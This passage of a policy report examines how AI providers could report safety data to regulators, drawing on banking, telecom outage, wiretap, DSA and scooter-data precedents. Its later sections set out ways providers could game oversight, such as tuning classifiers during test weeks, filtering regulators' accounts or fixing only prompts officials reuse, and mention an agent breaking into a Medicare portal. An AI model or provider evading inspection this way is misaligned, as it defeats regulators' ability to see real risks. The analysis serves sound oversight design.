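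Critics objected even more strongly to the personal data. The original plan would have stored customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. The SEC dropped the Social Security numbers and full dates of birth in 2020. In February 2025 it also stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of most American customers. Officials can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across brokers, and ask the broker for a name when needed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, still calls the trail one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in finance. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *In NCLA Amicus Win, Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC Order* (2025) adds that Congress never authorized the trail.

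But in July 2025 opponents persuaded a federal appeals court to strike down the SEC's 2023 plan for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail. The plan let the exchanges, which ran the database, pass all of their costs to brokers, who did not control it, and the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis, according to National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025). The ruling left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025).

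The SEC then adopted a two-year interim plan that splits the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). In February 2026 it declined to immediately stop the operators from spending money raised under the old plan (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*). The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities, which had won the first case, have challenged a further SEC order in the same court. SIFMA, the industry's main trade group, supported them in May (*Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae*, 2026), and so did twelve members of Congress led by Senator Tom Cotton (*Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress*, 2026).

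An AI interface based only on an agency's order would be open to the same challenges. A statute that specifies the data and who pays, and excludes users' identities, would remove most of the grounds for them.

### Push and pull in practice

Most of the channels described so far use push reporting, in which firms prepare and send the data. Crisanto and colleagues looked at ten authorities that were modernizing their systems in 2020 and found that only the National Bank of Rwanda already pulled data from firms.

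Rwanda's system covers more than 600 institutions, including banks, insurers, pension funds and mobile-money operators. Each institution runs a script that copies records of individual customers and loans into a separate database, using the central bank's definitions. The central bank then collects the data over an encrypted connection, monthly or in some cases daily, and software checks them for errors. Officials never enter the institutions' live systems, so a faulty query can't interrupt payments. The project also forced firms to clean up customer records, and some had to digitize their loan applications.

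This design gives the firm less control over the data than push reporting does, but the firm still writes the script that fills the database. To verify the data, a regulator would have to inspect the script or compare samples with the original records.

Austria standardized the data that banks report but left the banks to extract it. Its central bank and commercial banks agreed on common definitions and wrote the calculations in a form close to computer code. One rule, for example, determines whether a loan is 90 days overdue. Banks upload standardized raw data to a shared platform, AuRep, which generates the reports automatically, according to *Trade data initiatives aim to unify regulatory reporting*. Two banks with identical loans should therefore report identical figures, whereas under older methods each bank interpreted written instructions for itself.

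Britain tried to go further by publishing reporting rules as code that banks' computers could run. *Digital regulatory reporting*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes two pilots that the FCA and the Bank of England ran in 2018 and 2019. The first explored whether such code could automate reporting, and the second assessed whether it would be worth the money. But the FCA's *Digital Regulatory Reporting Phase 2 Viability Assessment* cautions that its cost figures came from limited surveys and were only indicative. In 2020 the Bank of England also raised the possibility of pulling data from firms instead of having firms send it, which prompted worries about security, according to WatersTechnology's *UK watchdogs run into security fears*.

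The later program was more modest. The Bank of England and FCA's *Transforming Data Collection* lists its aims as common data standards, modern instructions and integrated reports. By 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority was proposing gradual reform instead of a complete redesign.

Crisanto and colleagues explain that automation is hard because code can't replace judgment about how risky an asset is, and because it is unclear who is liable for a wrong report if the regulator's code contains a mistake. Detailed records also need strong protection against theft, and may lead the public to think officials can prevent every failure.

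For AI, Austria's approach would suit figures that are simple to calculate, such as request volumes. Providers could also run a shared program to count flags and actions taken, so that a ban or a blocked answer meant the same thing at each company. Their classifiers could still differ in what they count as misuse.

### Looking better on the reporting date

In 2007 and 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers used a device called Repo 105 to look less indebted. In an ordinary repo, the borrower keeps the bond on its balance sheet, because it has to buy the bond back. Lehman handed over bonds worth at least $105 for every $100 it borrowed, and used the extra margin to justify recording the deal as a sale. It then worked as follows:

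1. Shortly before the quarter ended, Lehman exchanged bonds for cash and removed the bonds from its balance sheet.
2. It used the cash to pay off other debts, so both its assets and its debts looked smaller.
3. It reported its figures for the last day of the quarter.
4. A few days later it borrowed again and bought the bonds back.

Anton Valukas, the examiner appointed by the bankruptcy court, found in 2010 that Lehman had moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet in this way in the second quarter of 2008. This lowered its reported net leverage from 13.9 to 12.1. Regulators did not know, although the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had staff inside the firm by then. Evaluators at an AI company could similarly miss what nobody shows them.

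Banks can also shrink their business for a few days without breaking any rule. Under the leverage ratio, a bank must hold enough capital for its total exposures. A hypothetical bank with €4 billion of capital and €100 billion of exposures has a ratio of 4%. If it cuts its exposures to €80 billion for the last three days of a 90-day quarter, it can report 5%. Its average exposure over the quarter would still be €99.3 billion, for a ratio of 4.03%.

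European banks manage their year-end ratios on a large scale. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, looked at repos at 23 large banks from 2014 to 2023 and found year-end drops that sometimes exceeded 20% of the third-quarter amount. Demand might also fall at year-end, so a drop alone does not prove that banks are managing their ratios.

*Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, by Bassi, Behn and colleagues, therefore examines confidential records of individual repos. Banks trying to improve a reported figure would cut only the loans that would still be on their books on the reporting date. They would have to stop making longer loans well in advance, but could keep lending overnight until just before the date. The paper finds this pattern, driven mainly by the leverage ratio and the extra requirements for the largest banks.

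A bank gains almost nothing from a brief cut if it must report an average. According to the consultancy FedFin, the US uses daily averages for its leverage ratio, while some other countries have used quarter-end snapshots. The economist Benjamin Munyan found that non-US banks removed about $170 billion from one American repo market at the end of each quarter. The contrast with US banks supports averaging, though American and foreign banks differ in other ways too. The European Parliament also proposed averages for large EU banks, according to BloombergQuint's *European Banks Exploit a Weakness to Cut $145 Billion in Trades*.

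In January 2017, Britain moved from averaging month-end figures to averaging daily ones. Antonis Kotidis and Neeltje van Horen found in a Bank of England working paper that the affected dealers then supplied less repo funding to their smaller clients, while other dealers filled some of the gap. Banks could no longer escape the requirement between reporting dates, so it affected their business every day. Daily averaging therefore had a drawback, but it also let regulators see the bank as it usually was.

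The Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, said in 2018 that this kind of window dressing was unacceptable. FedFin points out that the Committee later proposed additional disclosures, which would not have been necessary if the statement had stopped the practice.

An AI provider could do something similar by assigning extra reviewers or lowering a classifier's threshold during a known test week. A regulator should ask for averages over the whole period and figures for the worst day, because an average can hide a safeguard that failed for six hours. The regulator could also pick dates at random afterwards and ask for those days' records.

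### Too many warnings

US banks must file a suspicious-activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of them, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Banks and other firms also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, whether or not anything looked suspicious.

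Banks have a strong incentive to report too much. Suppose a report costs a bank $100 to prepare, and not filing it carries a 1 in 5,000 chance of a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $200, so the bank files even if it thinks the customer is almost certainly innocent. Lawyers call this defensive filing. Mondaq's *SAR quality over quantity* attributes it mainly to fear of criticism from bank examiners and warns that it can delay the review of urgent evidence.

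Nobody knows what share of the reports is useful. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large banks and found that police or other investigators followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the useful share may be higher.

According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases that the Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation arm opened in 2025 involved a main subject who appeared in at least one bank filing. But only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing, and about nine in ten of those began with a suspicious-activity report. The 88.6% figure doesn't show that the filings helped, and some banks file only after an investigator has asked them about a customer.

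According to FBI figures, subjects of investigations in five of its main programs appeared in about 20,000 suspicious-activity reports filed that year, or 0.4% of the total. This share does not measure how useful the reports are, because it leaves out other agencies and any case that had not yet begun.

FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 users of its database, and 91% said the data were valuable for detecting and deterring crime, though FinCEN cautions that low response rates may make the results less useful. Reports can therefore be helpful to the investigators who search them, even if most are never opened.

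Better feedback would help, but the agencies have struggled to provide it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that FinCEN wasn't sure how other agencies used the reports (Baumann, 2022, *GAO*). The Justice Department had not supplied the arrest and conviction figures Congress required, according to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*. Anthony (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that FinCEN still withholds much of the data needed to judge the system. The GAO has since suggested reducing the number of unused cash reports, for example by raising the $10,000 threshold.

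The same incentives would be worse for chatbot users' privacy. If a law punished every missed case but allowed unlimited reports, the hypothetical provider from earlier could protect itself by sending the government all 100,899 conversations its classifier flagged in a week, including 99,999 harmless ones. The law could instead require a person to review each case before the provider reports it, and require the authority to publish how many reports it opened and how many led to action.

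### Units and counterparties

Financial reporting channels work as well as they do partly because money is a standard unit. A euro has the same value at every bank, and accountants have agreed over many years on how to value most assets. Even so, banks needed detailed definitions before their reports were comparable.

AI companies have no equivalent of accounting standards for most of what a regulator wants to count. One provider might treat an agent's week of work as a single conversation, while another might count every exchange with a tool. Two trained reviewers may disagree about whether a chemistry question is misuse. Tokens are easier to count because providers charge business customers for them, but different models divide text differently. Officials could track one model's token count over time, but they couldn't compare its rate of misuse with a competitor's.

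The lack of a second report is harder to overcome. Both parties to a derivative keep a record and have a financial interest in getting it right. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon will not send the government a matching report. In a few cases, though, another organization does have its own record:

| What the provider reports | Who else has a record | What a comparison could reveal |
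|---|---|---|
| Requests to a model on another company's servers | The host | Traffic missing from the provider's count |
| Tokens sold to a business customer | The customer, from its bills | Understated use |
| An agent's break-in to an outside system | The organization it attacked | An incident the provider missed or left out |
| Misuse in a conversation | Usually nobody | Nothing |

The first two comparisons would take little extra work, because companies already keep these figures for billing. They would also give a regulator a total to check the provider's other numbers against. If the host counted 100 million requests and the provider had run its classifier on only 80 million, officials would know that a fifth of the traffic had gone unscreened. But where one company develops, hosts and sells access to a model, as Google does with Gemini, the host's record is not independent.

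For the last row, the regulator has to create a second opinion by having its own reviewers read a sample of conversations.

AI regulators do have one advantage, which is that they would deal with far fewer parties. ESMA received derivatives reports from 184,000 parties in 2025, whereas there are only about five leading AI developers. Officials could meet with all of them together to settle definitions, and could investigate each discrepancy individually.

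## What telecom, platform and transport reporting shows

Phone companies, social networks and scooter firms also report to governments. They report network failures, deleted posts and individual trips, which are closer to what an AI provider would report than a bank's balance sheet is.

### When a phone outage counts

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecom regulator, uses a formula to decide which network failures a phone company must report:

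user-minutes = duration in minutes × users potentially affected

Under the FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2004), a company generally has to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches at least 900,000 user-minutes. The first three outages in the table are hypothetical.

| Outage | Users | Minutes | User-minutes | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 10,000 | 60 | 600,000 | No |
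| Small town, longer | 10,000 | 90 | 900,000 | Yes |
| Large city | 1 million | 25 | 25 million | No, too short |
| AT&T, February 2024 | 125 million devices | 720 | 90 billion | Yes |

The AT&T outage measured 90 billion user-minutes under the formula, 100,000 times the reporting threshold. The true loss of service was smaller because most customers reconnected within a few hours, but the formula is meant only to determine which outages need a report.

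Mobile customers move around, so a company can't know exactly how many people a failed switch cut off. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Outage reporting requirements*, it must estimate the number by multiplying the number of disabled cell sites by its average number of users per site. Suppose an operator has 10 million users and 20,000 sites, or 500 users per site. If a fault disables 40 sites for 45 minutes, the total is 40 × 500 × 45 = 900,000 user-minutes, and the operator must report it. The average is the same for a site in Manhattan and one in a desert, so the estimate may be far off for a particular place. But any two engineers would get the same answer, so the company has little room to argue that an outage fell below the reporting threshold.

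Some phone companies wanted to count blocked calls instead. The FCC refused because that would greatly undercount the people at risk. An outage at 3 a.m. blocks few calls, but it could leave many people unable to call for help if an earthquake struck.

Other triggers don't depend on the number of users. For example, the 2004 rules required companies to report when certain routers couldn't process 911 calls for 30 minutes.

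### Three reports on one outage

A wireless company must send the FCC a notification within 120 minutes of discovering a reportable outage, an initial report within 72 hours and a final report within 30 days. State AI laws usually allow 72 hours or 15 days for the first report.

The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage* (2024) illustrates this sequence. The outage began at 2:45 a.m. Central time, so it became reportable at 3:15 a.m. If AT&T had recognized this immediately, its notification would have been due by 5:15 a.m., its initial report by 25 February and its final report by 23 March. Full service took at least 12 hours to return, so the notification would have reached officials while they could still act on it.

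The Congressional Research Service's *Cellular Network Outage Reporting and Restoration During Disasters* (2025) explains that companies can send the first notice early because they can withdraw it if the outage turns out to be too small to report. An AI company that isn't yet sure whether its agent broke into a system would benefit from the same option.

FCC staff could not explain the AT&T outage from the reports alone, so they also demanded written answers and interviewed employees. They found that an employee had installed misconfigured equipment without the peer review that AT&T's own procedures required. The network then shut down automatically to contain the error. The outage blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911.

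Telling a regulator also doesn't warn the people affected. AT&T restored the infrastructure of FirstNet, the network it runs for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, by 5:00 a.m. but did not start notifying FirstNet customers of the outage until 5:53. Federal rules now call for phone companies to alert affected 911 centers within 30 minutes of discovering a problem, by telephone and in writing, using contact details they confirm every year. Under a similar rule, OpenAI's warning about Medicare might not have gone to a public tip-off inbox.

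### Gaps in the outage reports

The FCC made reporting compulsory after considering a voluntary scheme that the industry had proposed. The Department of Homeland Security was willing to accept voluntary reporting if every carrier firmly committed to it, but the FCC found no evidence that they would.

The FCC's separate disaster reporting system was voluntary when it began in 2007, and satellite companies can still choose whether to use it. None has ever filed a report, according to the agency's *Resilient Networks* (2026). Storms and floods rarely disable satellites, though, which weakens this as evidence against voluntary reporting.

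Compulsory rules can also become outdated. As of 2021, companies did not have to report internet outages. When Verizon's internet service failed in the northeastern US that year, the FCC had to compile its own account, *Incident Report* (2021). The wireless rule's user-minute trigger still refers to telephone service and associated data of the "2nd generation or lower", a technology from the 1990s.

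Even a complete report leaves out much of the harm, because a phone company doesn't know why somebody was calling. After a Verizon outage of at least ten hours in January 2026, the FCC therefore asked the public whether anyone had suffered harm because they could not reach 911, and how hospitals and emergency services had coped (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Seeks Information*, 2026).

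### Who reports and who can read the reports

Many phone companies own no network and resell service on someone else's. The FCC found that resellers filing disaster reports tended to guess at the state of equipment they did not run, or to pester its owner for information. Officials also risked counting the same broken cell site twice. In May 2026 the FCC exempted resellers from disaster reports, which cover equipment. It still required them to report ordinary outages, because a reseller can see which of its customers lost service and the network's owner often cannot.

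This division would suit AI. The host could report failures of the servers and filters it runs, and the application developer could report the effects on its users. Using the same identification number in both reports would stop officials from counting one event twice.

Outage reports can reveal where a network is weak, so the FCC has presumed them confidential since 2004. At first it shared them only with the Department of Homeland Security. In 2021 it voted to open them to other agencies, and state agencies have been able to apply for direct access since 30 September 2022, the FCC explains. A state agency gets read-only access if it shows that it has a legal responsibility for emergencies and certifies that it will protect the data. It normally receives at most five user accounts, and its staff must take security training every year.

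Some industry groups had warned that the data would confuse state officials. The FCC seems to have become more worried about making access too hard, since it proposed removing barriers to sharing with the states (FCC, 2025). An AI authority could avoid most of this delay by deciding at the start which other agencies need each kind of report.

### Counting incidents in Europe

Telecom companies in the EU report major incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA publishes anonymized totals each year, most recently in *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025). The first two rows below come from ENISA's annual summaries, and the others from Security Affairs' *ENISA provides data related to major telecom security incidents in 2021*.

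| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 170 | 168 |
| User-hours lost, all causes | 841 million | 5,106 million |
| User-hours lost to system failures | 419 million | 363 million |
| Share of incidents that were malicious | 4% | 8% |
| Share related to failures at other companies | 29% | 22% |

ENISA attributes the sixfold rise in the second row to a single Europe-wide incident, which three countries each reported separately, so the rise doesn't show that Europe's networks became six times less reliable. Losses from system failures, usually the most common cause of incidents, fell in the same year. Malicious incidents roughly doubled, but the increase was only from about 7 to about 13, which could be chance.

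National figures can look very different from ENISA's. Romania alone counted 861 incidents in 2024, according to Mobile Europe's *Romania's telcos are fixing faults faster*. External causes, such as power cuts and cables cut by builders, accounted for 798, and system errors for only 40. The national count includes many small local faults that never reach ENISA's list of major incidents. Romania and ENISA also sort causes differently, so these figures don't show that Romania has unusually good software.

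An AI authority that collected only severe incidents could likewise misjudge what usually goes wrong. The quarterly reports of near misses suggested earlier would help prevent this.

### How a wiretap works

Police access to phone calls is a much older monitoring interface than anything in AI, and it carries content as well as statistics. In the US, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 makes carriers build networks that can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Such a tap generally works as follows:

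1. A judge issues an order that names a phone number or account and sets a time limit.
2. An employee of the carrier checks the order and enters the target into the interception system.
3. The network copies the target's call data, such as the numbers dialed and the times, and the content if the order covers it.
4. The carrier's system converts the copy into a standard format and sends it to the police over a secure connection.

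European standards divide this handover into three channels, one for administrative messages, one for call data and one for content. An order that covers only call data therefore needs no content channel. The police can use the same equipment with every carrier, and they never log in to the network themselves.

This design limits what honest officials can obtain. But the carrier's equipment must be able to copy anyone's calls, because nobody knows in advance whom a judge will name. The court order is a legal limit, and the equipment could copy calls without one.

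### Athens and Salt Typhoon

In 2004, intruders planted hidden software in switches belonging to Vodafone's Greek subsidiary. The manufacturer, Ericsson, had built interception functions into the switches. Vodafone had not bought the accompanying program that manages and logs taps, so the intruders could turn on these functions without creating a log entry. They used them to send copied calls to prepaid phones they controlled.

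The intruders targeted about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several ministers. Vodafone noticed only because text messages began to fail in January 2005. Ericsson found the software in March, and Vodafone removed it almost at once, which alerted the intruders before the police could trace them. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in 2006. In 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the US embassy in Athens.

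An auditor could have exposed the operation simply by comparing the taps running in the switches with the court orders on file, because about 100 taps had no order.

In 2024, US officials disclosed that the Chinese espionage group Salt Typhoon had broken into several American phone companies. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon’s Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers* reports that some of the intrusions reached systems that support court-ordered surveillance. The intruders used stolen passwords and old flaws, including one in Cisco equipment that had been public since 2018. Access to these systems could show a foreign government which of its agents the FBI was watching, even without listening to any calls.

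The carriers have struggled to remove the intruders from equipment that keeps few logs. In February 2026 an FBI official warned that the threat was still very much ongoing (Johnson, 2026, *FBI*).

The FCC responded in January 2025 by ruling that CALEA obliges carriers to protect their networks from such intrusions. Privacy advocates, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center, supported the ruling (EPIC, 2025). After a change of leadership, the FCC withdrew it that November, calling it unlawful and ineffective. Carriers still had a clear duty to build the access, but the FCC no longer read CALEA as imposing a general duty to secure the network around it.

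Two known break-ins show that a single breach of an interception system can expose a prime minister's calls or a country's list of suspected spies. A system that let a regulator open any chatbot conversation at will would be a similar target. The known break-ins don't show how often interception systems fail, because successful spies try to stay hidden.

### Probes in people's homes

Regulators can sometimes collect their own data. In 2011 the FCC began publishing the results of home internet speed tests run by small devices that volunteers plugged into their routers. Each device regularly downloaded and uploaded test files when nobody was using the connection, and recorded the speed and delay. It did not need to record which websites the household visited.

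In the FCC's first results, providers delivered an average of 87% of their advertised download speeds at busy times. A year later the average was 96%, and Cablevision had risen from about half of its advertised speed to more than 100%. Publishing the results probably contributed to the improvement because the FCC named each provider, though some would have upgraded their networks anyway.

The method needs few homes. If a fifth of a company's customers had slow connections, probes in 400 randomly chosen homes would measure that share to within about four percentage points. But volunteers may be unusually interested in their internet speed, and a company that knew which homes had probes could give them better service.

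The test accounts discussed earlier would be probes for AI, and officials could also use them to measure errors and downtime. But neither kind of probe can show how other people use the service, so officials would still need the provider's data on misuse.

### A public record of every deleted post

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has created the nearest thing to a machine-readable safety feed from technology companies. When an online platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons. Most platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

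Suppose a video app deletes a clip that its software has classified as harassment. According to *Automated Transparency* (2024) and *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must cover:

- what the platform did, where the restriction applies and for how long;
- the facts behind the decision, including whether somebody had reported the clip;
- whether software detected the clip or made the decision;
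- the law or the platform's rule that the clip broke, and why;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

*Record Sufficiency* calls this the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed contents.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) audits the roughly 353 million statements that the eight largest social networks filed in the first 100 days, or about 41 a second. TikTok filed 185 million (1.36 per monthly user), Facebook 79 million (0.31) and Pinterest 60 million (0.49).

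TikTok's high figure could mean that its users break more rules, that its rules are stricter, that its software catches more, or that it files a statement for actions that others don't count. The database doesn't show which of these explanations apply. It contains only platforms' decisions, so it doesn't show the harmful posts they missed. A count of blocked chatbot answers would have the same limitation.

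Auditors also found that only 3 of 16 very large platforms filled in the optional field for the content's language. Without that information, officials can't tell whether a platform moderates Hungarian as carefully as English. Nearly all the statements cite a platform's own terms instead of a law, and many use the category "scope of platform service", which could cover almost anything, so a company can fill in every required field and still reveal little.

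The audit compared the database with the same companies' transparency reports. If a report lists 80% of a platform's decisions as made by software and the database lists none, at least one must be wrong. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies.

Some of this was the Commission's fault. The audit concludes that the database's structure did not fully suit what platforms needed to report. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) also describes platforms misusing certain fields, and says that many transparency reports don't explain how companies compiled their statistics and that the reports' varying layouts make them hard to compare. The Commission has since introduced common templates for these reports, covering data from July 2025 onwards.

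The FCC had a similar problem with a much simpler reporting form. Cable companies often seemed unsure whether to enter a failed phone line as "cable telephony" or internet-based phone service, so the figures for both were unreliable. In 2026 the FCC merged the two fields, since the distinction rarely mattered in an emergency.

The European database has still been useful. Outsiders could find its faults within months because the records were public and in one format. Nobody outside government can check the FCC's outage reports this way. An AI authority could publish similar records of account bans, with the date, category of harm, method of detection and result of any appeal. It would have to withhold details that could help people evade the safeguards, and combine the rarest categories so that nobody could recognize a banned user.

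### Scooter trips in Los Angeles

In 2018 the Los Angeles Department of Transportation (LADOT) had little information about the thousands of rental scooters on the city's streets. It developed the Mobility Data Specification, a common format for scooter companies' data, and made using it a condition of their permits. Many other cities later adopted the format.

The specification supports both pull and push reporting. A city can query a company's records of past trips through one connection, and the company uses another to notify the city when a scooter enters service, starts a trip or ends one. The records include the scooter's identification number, when and where the trip began and ended, and the route, but not the rider's name. The city can also publish its rules, such as the boundaries of a no-parking area, in machine-readable form.

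Uber, which then owned the rental company Jump, refused to send some of the location data to protect its riders' privacy, and LADOT suspended Jump's permit in 2019. Privacy groups warned that trip data could identify riders even without their names. For example, if a trip starts outside the same house every morning and ends at an addiction clinic, anyone with the address can guess who took it.

The city could have done much of its work with less:

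| Task | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Enforce a limit on the number of scooters | Daily count of scooters in service |
| Remove badly parked scooters | Locations of parked scooters |
| Decide where to build bicycle lanes | Routes combined over many trips |

None of these tasks requires an ongoing record of every trip. The best argument for collecting one is that officials can calculate the totals themselves instead of trusting the companies. But inspectors could also check a company's count by visiting a random sample of streets.

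In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), a federal appeals court rejected a scooter rider's claim that collecting scooter location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The court reasoned that the rider had voluntarily given his location to the scooter company, and that the records covered separate short trips without identifying him. Both grounds look weaker since the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie*, which protected two hours of location data that a user had shared with Google.

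Even if *Sanchez* remains good law, it gives an AI regulator little support for collecting conversations. A scooter company needs to know where its own property is, and a record of one ride reveals much less about a person than an hour of questions about a divorce or an illness. The decision better supports collecting data about machines, such as a host's downtime.

### A trigger for failed safeguards

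An AI authority could adapt the FCC's formula to classifiers. If a classifier stops working, the number of conversations that nobody screens is

unscreened conversations = minutes of failure × conversations per minute

The hypothetical provider with 100 million conversations a week has about 9,900 a minute. A 30-minute failure would leave about 298,000 unscreened, and about three of those would be serious misuse at the usual rate. If word of the failure spread, there could be many more cases of misuse.

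The authority could require a report at 300,000 unscreened conversations. It should leave out the FCC's 30-minute minimum, because a provider with ten times the traffic would reach the threshold in about three minutes. The formula would also need a rule for partial failures, such as counting half the conversations if a faulty update made the classifier miss half the cases it normally caught.

Volume is a poor trigger for reporting control incidents, since a single agent broke into the Medicare portal. For these incidents, the authority could copy the FCC's 911 rules and require a report whenever an agent gets into an outside system without permission. It should also review the wording of the rules every year, or they could become tied to a type of model that nobody uses any more.

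The form should have few compulsory fields. Companies should be able to answer "unknown", but should have to explain an answer of "other". Before the rules take effect, the authority could give every provider the same 50 invented incidents to classify. If two companies put the same incident in different categories, the definitions need more work. The FCC also lets companies test new forms before using them. In 2026 it approved a one-click option for companies that file disaster reports by hand to state that nothing has changed since the previous day. To discourage them from clicking without checking, the FCC requires them to certify that the information is accurate and warns of penalties if it is not.

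The provider can send counts and incident forms automatically, because anyone who stole them would learn little about any user. Conversations should stay with the provider until an official asks for a particular sample. Each month, an auditor could compare the number of transcripts the provider's servers released with the number the regulator had authorized, a check that nobody carried out in Athens.

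## How providers can game reports and how to check them

Comparing released transcripts with authorized ones can expose an intruder, but not a provider that sends accurate but misleading figures. A provider could do this in five main ways, and these would distort different parts of an interface.

| Tactic | What it distorts | How an AI provider could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Define a harm narrowly | Misuse counts, incident reports | Count a conversation as planned violence only if the user names a target |
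| Move a classifier's threshold | Hit rates | Flag only the highest-scoring conversations |
| Leave out products, customers or test results | Usage statistics, transcript samples, evaluations | Report on the consumer app but not the API |
| Treat the regulator's traffic differently | Test accounts, queries | Apply stricter filters to accounts that officials use |
| Avoid looking | Misuse counts, incident reports | Run no classifier for a harm, so that there is nothing to report |

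### Accurate figures that mislead

Germany's Network Enforcement Act required social networks to report twice a year on complaints about illegal content. Facebook's first report listed 1,704 complaints, although the company had more than 32 million active users in Germany (Clifford Chance, 2019). Its special complaint form was hard to find, and many users reported illegal posts through the ordinary flagging button instead (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). The Federal Office for Justice concluded that Facebook had listed only a fraction of the complaints and fined it €2 million.

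A threshold change can be harder to notice. The hypothetical provider from earlier has 1,000 serious misuse cases a week, and its classifier catches 900 of them among 100,899 flags. Suppose the provider raises the threshold, and recall falls to 80% while the false-positive rate halves to 0.05%. It now reports about 50,800 flags, 800 of them real. Misuse seems to have halved and precision has risen from 0.9% to 1.6%, but the number of missed cases has doubled to 200.

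A reported count can depend heavily on the threshold a provider sets. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, according to Awesome Capital's *Regulatory Theater* (2025), a blog post that summarizes reporting by Reuters. A count of banned advertisers would therefore have left out an advertiser that Meta considered 90% likely to be a fraudster.

Omissions can distort a rate as well as a total. If 400 of the provider's 1,000 cases came from 80 million conversations in its app and 600 from 20 million through the API, a report on the app alone would give a rate of 0.5 per 100,000, half the true rate.

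Companies can also leave out their worse test results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the team also submitted its own versions to measure the effect. The researchers want the site to ban companies from retracting scores. A regulator could similarly require providers to register each safety evaluation before running it and file every result.

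A company can keep a problem out of its reports without hiding anything it knows by not looking for the problem. In 2023 Meta found that it had ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of about 100,000 valid user reports of scam ads, according to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*. Reporting rules can encourage this behavior if they penalize a provider for the misuse it finds but not for failing to search, because searching less is then the easiest way to comply.

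### Behaving differently for inspectors

Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the government's violation notice, which lists the software's inputs: the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, the wheels turn on rollers and nobody steers. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

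Volkswagen's cars had the software from the 2009 model year onward, but regulators did not uncover it until 2015. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with a non-profit, had raised questions about the emissions, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen admitted the deception after the agencies demanded an explanation. A week after the violation notice, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add screening for such devices to its checks, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

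Uber used software called Greyball to identify inspectors. Fortune (2017) reported that the software looked for ride requests made near enforcement agencies and for credit cards that seemed to belong to government workers. Uber could then show those users that no cars were available, or cancel their rides. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts when it entered the city illegally in December 2014, and that 16 of them belonged to officials. Uber refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in two weeks. One officer booked four rides within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled.

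Meta's method of keeping scam ads out of regulators' searches came closest to what an AI provider could do with a regulator's queries. Reuters described it in December 2025 from internal documents (republished in Carrier Management, 2025). Japanese officials were using Meta's public Ad Library to search for scams. Meta staff identified the most popular keywords and celebrity names, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wanted such ads to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Eventually, staff found no scam ads for four days in a row. Japan did not impose the advertiser identity checks that Meta had feared, and Meta adopted the tactic in other countries.

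Meta replied that it was not misleading anyone, because it deleted these ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is a fair point about the ads it found. But if a country had 10,000 scam ads and officials' searches would return 500 of them, deleting those 500 would remove only 5% of the scam ads, and officials repeating their searches would find none. An AI provider could similarly fix its model's responses to any prompts that officials reused, without fixing the same problems elsewhere.

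### Telling error from intent

Some misleading data result from mistakes. Facebook gave academics a dataset on how Americans used links on its site, but the data left out everyone whose political leanings the company couldn't detect, about half of its US users. Fabio Giglietto, a professor at the University of Urbino, discovered the problem by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published, according to Engadget. The company blamed a "technical error".

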